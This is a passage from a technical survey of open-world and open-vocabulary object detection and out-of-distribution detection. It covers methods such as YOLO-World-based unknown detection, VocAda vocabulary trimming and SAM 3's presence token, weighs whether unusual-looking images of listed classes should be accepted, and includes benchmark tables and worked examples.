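A background entry can only discard a region. To report the sofa on the road, a detector needs an output for objects that are not on the user's list. Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021) set a task that requires such an output in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, before open-vocabulary detectors became common. In their task, the detector marks an object as unknown if it has not learned the object's class. People later label some of these objects, and the detector learns the new classes without forgetting the old ones.

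An open-vocabulary detector makes the last step easier because the user can add a name. But *Open World Object Detection in the Era of Foundation Models* (2023) points out that such a detector has no built-in way to report an object whose name it wasn't given. The simplest fix is a generic entry such as "a photo of an object", which should match the sofa better than it matches the road, but also describes every car, person and bicycle.

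Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Open Vocabulary to Open World*, start from this generic entry and a detector called YOLO-World. They want to correct two of the detector's errors. It ignores objects unlike anything on the list, and it gives a listed name to objects that resemble a listed class. These errors correspond to the two sofas in the earlier table.

For the ignored objects, they construct a vector that stands for unlisted classes:

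$$w_U = w_0 - \alpha\,\frac{\bar{w}}{\|\bar{w}\|}$$

where $w_0$ is the text vector for "object", $\bar{w}$ is the average vector of the listed names and $\alpha$ is a weight. Taking the dot product with a region vector $z$ shows what the subtraction does:

$$w_U \cdot z = w_0 \cdot z - \alpha\,\frac{\bar{w} \cdot z}{\|\bar{w}\|}$$

A region scores high against $w_U$ if it looks like an object but not like the average listed class. When the user adds a name, the average changes, and $w_U$ is recomputed without any training. But the penalty for resembling listed classes depends only on their average, so an unlisted van can still match "car" better than it matches $w_U$, and the detector will then call it a car.

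Multi-scale contrastive anchor learning deals with the van. For each listed class $i$, Li and colleagues train a small network that converts the detector's image features into a new vector $z_i$. Training moves features of that class towards a reference vector $\mu_i$, called an anchor, and moves features of other classes and the background away from it. The network does this at several image resolutions, to cover both large and small objects. The detector then computes

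$$S = -\max_i\, \mu_i \cdot z_i$$

which is high when a region is far from every anchor. A van might match the name "car" well and still be far from where training placed the cars. The final decision combines both parts.

| Best match | Score $S$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| no entry matches | any | background |
| a listed name | low | that name |
| a listed name | high | "unknown" |
| the vector $w_U$ | any | "unknown" |

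This rule gives the bare road and the sofa different outputs, which a vector of zeros does not. Li and colleagues tested it on a benchmark that combines MS-COCO with Pascal-VOC, and on nuScenes, a collection of real driving scenes. Both tests add classes in stages, and the table covers the first stage. "Unlisted objects found" is the share of unlisted objects that the detector marks as unknown, and the last column counts those that it gives a listed name.

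| Test | Method | Unlisted objects found | mAP on listed classes | Unlisted objects given a listed name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO and VOC | YOLO-World with "object" | 16.6% | 71.9% | 9,070 |
| COCO and VOC | full method | 73.5% | 72.1% | 1,038 |
| nuScenes | YOLO-World with "object" | 2.1% | 21.8% | 12,316 |
| nuScenes | without anchors | 24.5% | 30.0% | 18,241 |
| nuScenes | "object" instead of $w_U$ | 28.8% | 28.2% | 1,653 |
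| nuScenes | full method | 45.5% | 28.1% | 1,724 |

The first stage of the nuScenes test lists only vehicles, and later stages add pedestrians and other road users. The generic entry "object" was nearly useless here, and the full method still missed more than half of the unlisted objects. The version without anchors found more of them than YOLO-World did, but it also gave more of them vehicle names. Li and colleagues attribute this to a separate change, adjusting the vectors of the listed names to the driving scenes, which led to more detections of every kind. Adding the anchors removed about nine tenths of the wrong vehicle names.

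A competing method, EO-OWOD, confused only 223 unlisted objects with listed ones on nuScenes, but it found just 1.4% of the unlisted objects. Li and colleagues note that a detector can keep the number of confusions low by making very few predictions. Their main measure rises with each unlisted object found but doesn't fall when the detector draws "unknown" boxes around shadows or patches of road, so it can't show how often a car that brakes for unknown objects would brake when nothing is there.

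The method is also not zero-shot, because both the adjusted names and the anchors require labelled boxes of the listed classes. Li and colleagues matched YOLO-World's accuracy of 35.7% on LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes, using only class names, but that result covers only listed classes. A user who types in a new list can compute $w_U$ immediately but would have no anchors to separate the van from the cars.

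### Trimming the list for each image

Shortening the list can also prevent wrong labels. *Test-time Vocabulary Adaptation for Language-driven Object Detection* presents VocAda, which removes names that seem irrelevant to the image. In one of the paper's examples, the detector Detic labels a curling stone "teapot". A program that considers the whole scene, here a sports court, could drop "teapot" before the detector makes that mistake.

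VocAda prompts LLaVA-Next, a multimodal model, to describe every visible object, including those in the background. It extracts the noun phrases from the description and matches them to the user's list. One version uses CLIP's text encoder to keep the listed name closest to each phrase. The other version prompts a language model to pick the listed classes that are probably present. The detector then runs with only the remaining names.

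The table gives Detic's mAP, which counts a box as correct if its name is right and its overlap with the labelled box is at least half of their combined area. The tests on MS-COCO and Objects365 used different image encoders.

| Names given to Detic | MS-COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole list | 45.0% | 29.5% |
| Names chosen with CLIP | 46.7% | 30.3% |
| Names chosen by the language model | 47.1% | 32.1% |
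| Only the classes labelled in the image | 50.9% | 50.3% |

The last row shows how much the irrelevant names reduced accuracy. VocAda recovered about a third of that loss on MS-COCO and an eighth on Objects365.

The language model needs synonyms to do this. In the main tests, its instructions gave several alternatives for each class, such as "television" and "screen" for "TV". Without them, mAP on MS-COCO was 44.5%, slightly worse than with no trimming. The description might mention a sofa when the list had "couch", and the language model would discard "couch" even though the object was large and obvious.

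Removing the name of an object that is in the image turns a known object into an unknown one. If "couch" is removed from the list, the detector can only miss the couch or label it as something else. On MS-COCO, the language model kept 86.1% of the classes that were present, and 73.7% of the names it kept were correct. The CLIP version kept 94.8% of the classes that were present, but only 19.5% of the names it kept were correct.

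The CLIP version has another problem with unlisted objects, because it keeps a listed name for every noun phrase. If the description mentions a lamp and the list doesn't, it will keep the listed name closest to "lamp", which may be the name the detector would wrongly choose. The language model can leave the lamp unmatched. The deletion test would measure this directly, because an ideal selector would return an empty list for every image, but the experiments on VocAda measured only accuracy on listed classes.

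Speed is another limit. Detic alone took 0.1 seconds per image, compared with 5.6 seconds with the CLIP version and 10.7 seconds with the language model. The paper suggests faster software, and argues that a vehicle that already runs a multimodal model could reuse its descriptions. Without such speedups, the delay is too long for driving, though acceptable for sorting an archive.

### Pixels that no name covers

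A segmentation program that gives every pixel its best-matching name applies CLIP's closed-set assumption to each pixel. With the list "car, person, road", every pixel of a sofa would get one of those three names, unless the program had a threshold or a background entry.

SAM 3, Meta's segmentation model, avoids the forced choice by taking one phrase at a time and predicting whether each pixel matches it. If the user runs "car", "person" and "bicycle" separately, the sofa's pixels can be left out of all three masks. A pixel can also belong to two masks, such as those for "dog" and "animal". But the pixels outside every mask include the road as well as the sofa, so the two meanings of background are still merged.

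With only one phrase, no other name competes for the sofa. The model has to decide by itself that no car is present, and Carion and colleagues gave this decision a separate part of the network. A "presence token" estimates from the whole image whether the phrase applies to anything in it. Each candidate object $q$ then gets the score

$$p(q) = p(\text{present}) \times p(q \text{ matches} \mid \text{present})$$

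If the model gives a low probability that the image contains a car, every candidate gets a low score, even one that closely resembles a car. Carion and colleagues separated the two decisions because recognising what is in an image benefits from its overall context, while locating an object depends on local details.

They measured the yes-or-no decision with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the model is always right about whether the object is present and 0 if its answers are unrelated to the truth. The presence token raised the coefficient from 0.77 to 0.82. Training with hard negatives made a larger difference. Hard negatives are phrases for things that are absent from an image but that an earlier version of the model tended to find there.

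| Hard negatives per training image | Correlation for presence | Quality of masks when the object is present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

The masks of objects that were present hardly changed, so almost all the improvement came from recognising when an object was absent. Unlike CLIP's training, these examples teach the model that the correct answer can be "none".

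The overall score is mask quality multiplied by the correlation, so a model that reports every requested object as present in every image scores zero, however precise its masks are. Carion and colleagues also applied this measure to the boxes of several detectors, using a benchmark that includes requests for both present and absent objects. The table compares the results with ordinary accuracy on MS-COCO.

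| Model | Accuracy on MS-COCO | Score with absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| LLMDet-L | 55.6 | 6.8 |
| OWLv2, partly trained on LVIS | 46.1 | 24.5 |
| Grounding DINO-T | 45.7 | 3.4 |
| People | not tested | 74.0 |

LLMDet-L nearly equalled SAM 3 on MS-COCO but got only about an eighth of SAM 3's score on the other benchmark. Absent objects are probably not the only reason for this gap. The other benchmark's phrases are far more varied than MS-COCO's 80 class names, and it counts only detections with confidence above 0.5, which penalises detectors that give correct boxes low confidence. Carion and colleagues also built the benchmark and SAM 3's training data with much the same procedure, which may favour their model.

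A comparison on video suggests that some models do better when given competing names. GLEE, another open-vocabulary model, scored 20.8 on a benchmark with about 1,200 phrases when it received them all together, and 9.3 when it received them one at a time. One possible reason is that objects that would otherwise be wrongly matched to the requested name are matched to other names instead, as with negative names for CLIP. SAM 3 received one phrase at a time and scored 36.3.

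SAM 3 still made mistakes about absence. On the image benchmark, its correlation for presence was 0.82, compared with 0.94 for people. When Carion and colleagues replaced SAM 3's presence estimate with one from a separately trained multimodal model, the correlation rose to 0.86.

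## Whether unusual-looking images of listed classes should be accepted

If a user lists "dog", a pencil sketch of a dog and a night photograph of a dog both belong to a listed class. Under the list-based definition they are known inputs, and a system that labels them "unknown" is wrong. But a model may mislabel such images more often than ordinary photographs, so some researchers want systems to flag or reject them.

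### Defining the two shifts

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, describe an image by its attributes, which range from colour and texture to the shape of a bird's beak. Semantic attributes, written $Y_S$, determine the class. Covariate attributes, written $Y_C$, can vary freely without changing it. The two shifts are then

$$\text{semantic: } p_{\text{test}}(Y_S) \neq p_{\text{train}}(Y_S) \qquad\quad \text{covariate: } p_{\text{test}}(Y_C) \neq p_{\text{train}}(Y_C)$$

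Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of dogs and cats. Photographs of raccoons change the distribution of $Y_S$, sketches of dogs and cats change the distribution of $Y_C$, and sketches of raccoons change both.

Wang and colleagues give another pair of definitions, in terms of the images $X$ and their classes $C$. Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(C \mid X)$ stays the same, so the images differ but each would still get the same label. Under semantic shift, $P(C \mid X)$ changes while $P(X)$ stays the same, as when people change how they label the same images. This doesn't fit the raccoon, because photographs of raccoons are new images as well as a new class. Lin and colleagues instead define semantic shift as a test whose classes don't overlap with the training classes, which does fit the raccoon.

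### A list of names has no usual appearance

Semantic shift can be defined from a user's list without a training distribution, since an image is semantically shifted if no name on the list covers its class. Covariate shift is harder to define from a list, because an image can only look unusual in comparison with other images. CLIP lets the user define the known classes at the time of use, as *ClusterMine* (2025) notes, but the names don't come with any images. The list "dog, cat, horse" suits holiday photographs and a museum's engravings equally well, and among the engravings a colour photograph would be the unusual image.

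Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detection. Roughly, a new distribution is OOD if nearly all of its image-label pairs fall where a reference distribution has no probability. Blurry pictures of dogs meet this condition if the reference distribution contains only sharp photographs. Yet they also count a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution, because "dog" is a known label. The definition and this example agree only if the reference distribution already includes blurry pictures, so someone still has to decide which appearances it covers.

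The model's training images would be a poor reference for what a particular user finds unusual, and most developers don't release them, as Lin and colleagues note. CLIP's training images probably include many sketches but few pictures from infrared wildlife cameras. If they were the reference, every picture from such a camera would count as unusual, even those that are routine for its user. *COOkeD* (2025) uses the term "zero-shot shift" for cases where the user's own dataset is far from CLIP's training data, and separates this from covariate shift at test time.

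The images the user expects are a better reference for most purposes. The camera's owner could collect a few hundred pictures from an ordinary week and compare new ones with them. But the system then needs images as well as names, and the owner has to update the collection when conditions change, for example after the first snowfall.

Researchers usually take the reference from a benchmark's base dataset. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) includes a test whose base is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counts photographs of house numbers as covariate-shifted. This makes sense for a classifier trained only on MNIST, but less sense for CLIP, whose training data was never limited to MNIST or ImageNet. When researchers test CLIP with ImageNet as the base, "covariate-shifted" means different from ImageNet, whether or not the image is unusual for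 CLIP or for a user.

| Reference images | A sketch of a dog | An infrared picture of a dog from the user's wildlife camera |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's training images | probably common | probably rare |
| What the camera's owner expects | unusual | usual |
| ImageNet | unusual | unusual |

### When appearance is part of the name

Covariate attributes can change without changing the class, so which attributes count as covariate depends on how the user defines the classes. If a user lists "photograph of a dog" instead of "dog", the medium becomes part of the class, and a sketch of a dog belongs to no listed class. The change from photograph to sketch is then a semantic shift, although it was a covariate shift under the name "dog".

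Encoding the class name may erase the difference between a user who wants sketches accepted and one who doesn't. CLIP's usual template turns "dog" into "a photo of a dog", so both users can end up with almost the same text vector. But the word "photo" in the template doesn't make sketches unknown inputs for someone who typed "dog".

A user who does want to exclude sketches can add negative names for them. In an invented example, a sketch of a dog has similarities of 0.27 with "photograph of a dog" and 0.22 with "photograph of a cat". At CLIP's usual temperature, the first name gets a softmax share of 99.3%. If the user adds "sketch of a dog" as a negative name and its similarity is 0.31, the listed names' total share falls to 1.8%, and any reasonable threshold rejects the sketch. This works only if CLIP matches the sketch better with a name containing "sketch" than with one containing "photograph".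 The user also has to think of every medium to exclude, such as paintings, cartoons and embroidery.

### A sketch, a toy and a cake

According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024), the renditions that some robustness benchmarks use to vary appearance include toys as well as cartoons and paintings. Such a benchmark can therefore count a toy dog as a dog with an unusual appearance. Someone sorting pictures by subject might agree, but someone counting animals at a shelter would count neither the toy nor a sketch of a dog pinned to the wall. Whether these images should be accepted depends on whether the name "dog" covers depictions or only the living animal.

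A cake shaped like a skateboard is harder to judge, because its shape suggests one class and its material another. If the list has "cake", the image is a known input with an unusual appearance. If the list has only "skateboard", and the user means something to ride on, the image is unknown, even though it may match the name well. If both names are on the list, "cake" is the correct answer.

| Image | Name, and what the user means by it | Status |
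|---|---|---|
| Sketch of a dog | dog, in any medium | known |
| Sketch of a dog | photograph of a dog | unknown |
| Toy dog | dog, including depictions | known |
| Toy dog | dog, the living animal | unknown |
| Skateboard-shaped cake | cake | known |
| Skateboard-shaped cake | skateboard, for riding | unknown |

In each "unknown" row, the image resembles a listed class but should be rejected because of its class. Researchers disagree about the "known" rows, where the image clearly fits what the user meant but looks unlike the reference images.

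### The case for accepting them

Yang, Zhou and Liu observed that some researchers left covariate-shifted images (images of known classes that look different from the training images) out of their tests, and others counted them as unknown. Yang and colleagues object that this contradicts machine learning's primary goal of generalising beyond the training distribution. For example, a detector that rejects every sketch also rejects the sketches that the model could classify correctly.

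Full-spectrum detection divides test images into four groups: images like the training data, covariate-shifted images of known classes, unknown images that resemble the known ones (near-OOD), and unknown images that are very different (far-OOD). A good system gives high scores to the first two groups and low scores to the others.

In the paper's medical example, a system learns to identify COVID-19 from about 4,900 chest X-rays from one source. The covariate-shifted images are chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from two other sources, one of them a hospital in Hannover. The near-OOD images include X-rays of bones. If the system rejected every image that looked different from its training images, the hospital in Hannover could not use it.

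To make a score depend on content and not on style, they propose

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)}$$

Here $x$ stands for features from the end of the network, which reflect both content and style. The style features $x_n$ are the averages and standard deviations of the features in the first layer. Both probabilities measure how typical the features are of the training images. A known class in an unusual style lowers both, so the ratio should change little, whereas an unknown class in a familiar style lowers only $p(x)$. The derivation assumes that content and style are independent, which is doubtful for classes such as polar bears that mostly appear against snow. The score also requires training images, so a user with only a list of class names can't compute it.

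The argument for accepting unusual-looking images is simplest when the classes are a list of names chosen by the user. If "dog" covers sketches, then it correctly describes a sketch of a dog, so labeling the sketch "unknown" would be false. This conclusion doesn't require any reference images.

But the system can still misclassify an image whose class is listed. Accepting X-rays from Hannover, which belong to listed classes, means accepting diagnoses that may be wrong more often than usual. *COOkeD* criticises tests of zero-shot detection for ignoring classification accuracy, and *ΔEnergy* (2025) notes that full-spectrum benchmarks don't focus mainly on improving accuracy under covariate shift. In the COVID-19 test, all the images from the other two sources show infected patients, so a model that labelled every such image "infected" would make no mistakes on them.

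### The case for flagging them

Wang and colleagues accept that a classifier should ideally work well under covariate shift, but because its accuracy falls in practice, they argue that a system should also be able to detect the shift. Their example is a self-driving car whose vision system learned to recognise cars during the day. It needs a semantic detector to report that a bicycle is an unknown concept, and a covariate detector for driving at night, when the classes may be familiar but the system is likely to perform worse.

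If the second detector flags an image, the driver or the software could slow down without discarding the system's answers, so a flagged image can still be accepted.

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, add that an unusual appearance can matter even when the classifier is right. They separate changes of style, such as sketches instead of photographs, from changes in sensory conditions, such as different lighting, a different camera or a degraded sensor. In some specialised imaging, a change in sensory conditions can mean that the equipment is failing, which an engineer would want to know before the classifier starts making mistakes.

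Their detector doesn't use class names or a classifier. It splits each image into a smooth version and the remaining fine detail, then learns from ordinary images which detail normally accompanies which smooth version. Unusual noise makes the detail improbable. They also define a semantic shift as a change in the smooth version, and a covariate shift as a change in the detail given the smooth version. These don't work well as general definitions, because a photograph taken at night has a darker smooth version and would count as a semantic shift even though its class is the same. They fit sensor noise better than night-time photographs or sketches.

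Flagging depends entirely on the reference images. If they contain only daytime pictures, the detector will flag half of what a wildlife camera records. The model can also be right about an image that looks unusual. If it names 95% of night-time images correctly, a person who checks every flagged image will do nearly all of that work unnecessarily.

### Accepting only correct answers

Averly and Chao proposed a third position in 2023, which Baek and colleagues call model-specific OOD. Under this rule, the system should accept every image of a known class that the model classifies correctly, whether or not its appearance has shifted. It should reject every known-class image that the model misclassifies, along with all images of unknown classes.

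Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, use the same rule and call the task failure detection. If $h(x)$ is the model's answer, $y$ the true class and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of known classes, the ideal rejector is

$$r(x) = \begin{cases} 0 \text{ (accept)} & \text{if } y \in \mathcal{Y} \text{ and } h(x) = y \\ 1 \text{ (reject)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They argue that accepting every covariate-shifted image can cause serious safety problems. If a self-driving car misidentifies an object on a snowy night, it doesn't help that the object belongs to a listed class. The rule also matches how Miller and colleagues count successes, which requires a known image to get the right name.

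Baek and colleagues support the rule with images that vary widely in quality. They displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen and photographed them with the lights on or off and with many combinations of exposure settings, producing 202,000 images. In some, the object remained clear, so rejecting the whole collection would discard usable images. Others lost essential visual features. For example, a nearly black photograph of a dog is still labeled "dog", but no system could reasonably be expected to identify the dog from it.

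Viviers and colleagues object that the rule gives every model its own criteria for rejection. If one model labels a sketch of a dog correctly and another labels it a cat, then under the rule the first should accept the sketch and the second should reject it. They add that the rule depends on a robust classifier, so it can't help someone who mainly wants to detect covariate shift. The engineer with the failing sensor, for example, may not have a classifier.

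Under the list-based definition, the sketch is a known input for both models. Rejecting the second model's wrong answer limits the damage from its mistake but doesn't make the image unknown. A model that named every image wrongly could still have an ideal rejector, which would reject everything. Any test of this rule therefore needs to report how many correct answers the system gives as well as how reliably it rejects wrong ones.

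The rule also puts two different problems under one output. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that improving the rejection of one kind of failure can make another worse. They train two small sets of additional weights, each less than 1% of the size of the original network. One set learns from distorted copies of the training images, to handle covariate shift, and the other learns from images of other classes. They then combine the two sets:

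$$\tau = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{cov}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{sem}}$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is a change in the network's weights, not a temperature. A larger $\alpha$ favours rejecting new classes over staying reliable when appearance changes, so an operator could lower $\alpha$ in bad weather without retraining. But both sets of weights need training images, so the method isn't zero-shot.

### What the usual scores measure

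All three positions describe what an ideal system would do. Li and colleagues, in their paper on why detectors answer the wrong questions, argue that the usual scores don't match any such aim. They urge researchers to choose deliberately between generalising to changed images and detecting them. They expect users to prefer a model that keeps working in many applications, such as reading noisy images or scans from another hospital.

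They also argue that a classifier's predictions are a poor basis for a covariate detector. Designers choose network structures and train on altered copies of images to keep predictions the same when an image's appearance changes. The better this works, the less the predictions show about appearance. Training a model to be uncertain about unusual images can make detection easier, but in their tests one common method lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by over 10%. This supports keeping the covariate detector separate from the classifier, as Viviers and colleagues do.

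Modelling the usual images perfectly wouldn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues show this with an example in which each input is a single number. Known inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that rejects unusual inputs would reject −2 before 1, because −2 has a density of 0.05 under the known distribution and 1 has a density of 0.24. But −2 is about 400 times as probable under the known distribution as under the unknown one, while 1 is equally probable under both. Similarly, a sketch of a dog can be rare among the reference images but still much more likely to show a dog than anything unlisted.

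Li and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns classifiers trained only on the known classes. A classifier trained only to separate trucks from cars may never learn the features that separate a dog from a truck. CLIP has learned from a far wider range of images, so this part of the argument applies less to it. The score still does not match the aim, as the following example shows with invented similarities for the list "dog, cat".

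| Image | Similarity with "dog" | Similarity with "cat" | Softmax share of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.28 | 0.21 | 99.9% |
| Sketch of a dog | 0.24 | 0.17 | 99.9% |
| Photograph of a wolf | 0.26 | 0.20 | 99.8% |

The sketch matches both names less well than the photograph does, but the drop is the same for each name, so its softmax share is unchanged. The wolf ranks above the sketch by maximum cosine score but slightly below it by softmax share. If sketches also narrowed the gap between the names' scores, the softmax share would fall too. The choice of score can therefore change how a system treats unusual-looking images, even if the user didn't intend it to.

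### Three ideal rules on the same images

Suppose a test contains 1,000 images. Six hundred are clear photographs of listed classes, and the model names all of them correctly. Another 200 are sketches of listed classes, of which the model names 140 (70%) correctly and 60 incorrectly. The remaining 200 show unlisted classes. The table compares rules as if they worked perfectly, though no real detector would.

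| Rule | Images accepted | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept by class | 800 | 740 | 60 | 0 |
| Accept by correctness | 740 | 740 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept by appearance | 600 | 600 | 0 | 140 |

"Accept by appearance" means accepting images that both belong to a listed class and look usual. Both conditions are needed because a system that checked only appearance would accept all 200 unlisted images if they were clear photographs, and would give each a wrong name.

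Wang and colleagues propose a measure, outlier-aware accuracy, that can be applied here. It counts an accepted image as a success if its name is right, and a rejected out-of-distribution image as a success if its name would have been wrong. The score is the share of all images that are successes, and it can be averaged over many thresholds. In this example, the rule based on correctness scores 100%, the one based on class 94% and the one based on appearance 86%. The measure is designed to favour acceptance by correctness, so these scores don't show that this rule is best for every purpose.

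Accepting every image of a listed class, however unusual it looks, suits someone searching an archive for all pictures of a dog, including sketches. A wrong name does little harm because a person looks at the results, but a missed picture may never be found. This rule is also the right standard for testing whether a detector follows the user's list.

Accepting by correctness suits a system that acts on its answers without a person checking them. It is the best of the three rules in the table but the hardest to carry out. To apply it perfectly, the program would have to identify the 60 of the 200 sketches that it misnamed. It has only a score to decide by, so it will accept some of those 60 and reject some of the 140 it named correctly.

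Accepting by appearance suits cases where mistakes are very costly or nobody has measured the model's accuracy on the unusual images. If a correct answer is worth $b$, a wrong one costs $c$ and a rejection costs nothing, accepting a whole group of images with accuracy $a$ is worthwhile when

$$a\,b > (1-a)\,c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{c}{b} < \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If the model is 70% accurate on the sketches, accepting them is worthwhile only when the harm from a mistake is less than about 2.3 times the benefit of a correct answer. At 95% accuracy, the harm can be up to 19 times the benefit. The hospital that receives X-rays from a new machine would therefore need to test the model on some labelled X-rays from that machine before deciding whether to accept them.

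### Reporting two flags

A system could report separately whether an image belongs to a listed class and whether it looks unlike the reference images. The table shows possible outputs for a wildlife camera with "dog" on its list and reference images taken in clear weather.

| Image | Class flag | Appearance flag | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in clear weather | listed | usual | "dog" |
| Dog in fog | listed | unusual | "dog", with a warning |
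| Raccoon in clear weather | unlisted | usual | "unknown" |
| Raccoon in fog | unlisted | unusual | "unknown", with a warning |

Separate flags for unlisted classes and unusual appearances are useful because the problems have different remedies. If the class is unlisted, the user can add its name or ignore the image. A better picture won't fix that problem, but it may help if the appearance is unusual. Baek and colleagues suggest adjusting the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture to get images that the model can classify more easily, which may not be the images people like best.

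The list of class names is enough to compute a class flag, but the appearance flag needs reference images. A user without any could run CLIP on each image again with a second list, such as "clear photograph, blurry photograph, sketch, toy". This would detect only the kinds of appearance that the user named, and CLIP might confuse them.

An unusual appearance can also cause errors in the class flag. Fog, for example, may lower a dog's similarity to "dog" so much that the class flag wrongly reports an unlisted class. Zhu and Zhang found that a conventional classifier had more trouble separating known from new classes when the known images were corrupted. The user therefore has less reason to trust the class flag when the appearance flag is on, because "unknown" may only mean that the picture is too poor to tell.

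## What tests that vary class and appearance separately found

Most tests of rejection change class and appearance together, so a high score doesn't show which change the detector reacted to. Several groups have built tests that change one without the other, at first using classifiers trained on labelled images and later using CLIP.

### Digits and chest X-rays

In 2022 Yang, Zhou and Liu built the first full-spectrum tests, which count unusual-looking images of known classes as known. For the simplest one, they trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits. The known test images were 10,000 more MNIST digits, 9,298 digits from the USPS collection and 26,032 photographs of house numbers. The unknown images included notMNIST, a set of letters styled like MNIST's digits. They also ran the test without the USPS digits and house numbers.

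| Score | AUROC on notMNIST, MNIST digits only | AUROC on notMNIST, with shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| SEM | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Style features alone | 99.8% | not reported |

The score in the last row uses only SEM's style features, which contain little information about which symbol an image shows. It still separated letters from digits almost perfectly, so a detector could solve the ordinary test using appearance alone.

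The shifted digits made up 78% of the known images in the second column. If the classifier was the same in both runs, the softmax had an AUROC of about 17% on those digits, so a letter scored higher than a shifted digit in about five of every six pairs. Some of the low scores may have been appropriate, because a network trained only on MNIST probably misclassified many house numbers.

SEM, their score that discounts style, also did well in the COVID-19 test. Its average AUROC against bone X-rays and CT scans was 97.2%, compared with 21.7% for the softmax. But against CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles, its AUROC was only 52.5%, close to chance. This is probably because SEM divides by the probability of the style, so an image in a very improbable style gets a higher score, even if it shows an animal or a vehicle.

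### Corrupted photographs and drawings

Zhang and colleagues built a larger test on ImageNet for OpenOOD v1.5. They started with 45,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and added about 50,000 other images of the same classes:

- ImageNet-C: 10,000 photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur
- ImageNet-R: 30,000 drawings, toys and other renditions
- ImageNet-V2: 10,000 newly collected photographs

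The unknown images were the same as in the ordinary test. The AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten percentage points on the harder unknown images, which came from SSB-hard and NINCO. With a ResNet-50 classifier, the AUROC of maximum softmax fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

The AUROC for a mixed group of known images is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. The softmax results therefore imply an AUROC of about 47% for the added images alone, slightly worse than guessing.

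The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%, which implies it named only about 35% of the added images correctly. Someone who wants to accept only correct answers would want low scores for the other 65%. The AUROC counts those low scores as failures, so it can't show how often the detector rejected a correct answer.

AugMix, which trains the classifier on altered copies of its photographs, raised accuracy on the mixed test to 57.5%. Combined with a detector called SHE, it also raised AUROC for detecting the harder unknown images from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result in that test.

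### Unknown images that look like the known ones

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky designed ImageNet-OOD to change class while keeping appearance nearly constant, so they took its images from the same larger collection as ImageNet's. They compared these images with ordinary ImageNet photographs and with three sets of shifted images of known classes. The table gives AUROC for five of the nine detectors they tested, averaged over 13 conventional networks. OpenImage-O is a set of unknown images from a different source.

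| Detector | ImageNet and OpenImage-O | ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD | Sketches and ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 84.6% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |

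ViM and ASH-B, which use the network's internal features, clearly beat the softmax on OpenImage-O. On ImageNet-OOD their advantage disappeared, and none of the nine detectors beat the softmax by more than one percentage point. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky examined the images that caused the difference and found that ViM tended to reject pictures that resembled textures, while ASH-B tended to reject pictures containing text.

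Every value in the last two columns is below 50%, so in most pairs a drawing of a known class scored lower than a photograph of an unknown one.

These AUROCs include drawings that the classifier misnamed. For seven detectors, the researchers also set the threshold to reject 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images and counted how many correctly classified images it rejected.

| Detector | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
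|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |

Even the softmax, which did best on the shifted images, discarded more than half of the corrupted photographs that the classifier had classified correctly. This is strong evidence that the detectors penalised unusual appearance itself, not just the classification errors it causes.

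Three smaller experiments support this conclusion. In one, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky enlarged a photograph of an ostrich. The model still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence, and the photograph's softmax score was still higher than those of 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Its ViM score fell from higher than those of 99% of these images to higher than those of only 62%.

In another test, they matched ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD images by their distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, measured with a network trained on a different collection. At similar distances, ViM, Energy and ReAct still flagged the renditions more easily than the unknown classes. The softmax showed no statistically significant difference.

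They also ran detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned no classes, so a detector should perform at chance on every set of images. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they consistently scored blurred photographs as unknown and noisy ones as known.

### When a better score saves the wrong answers

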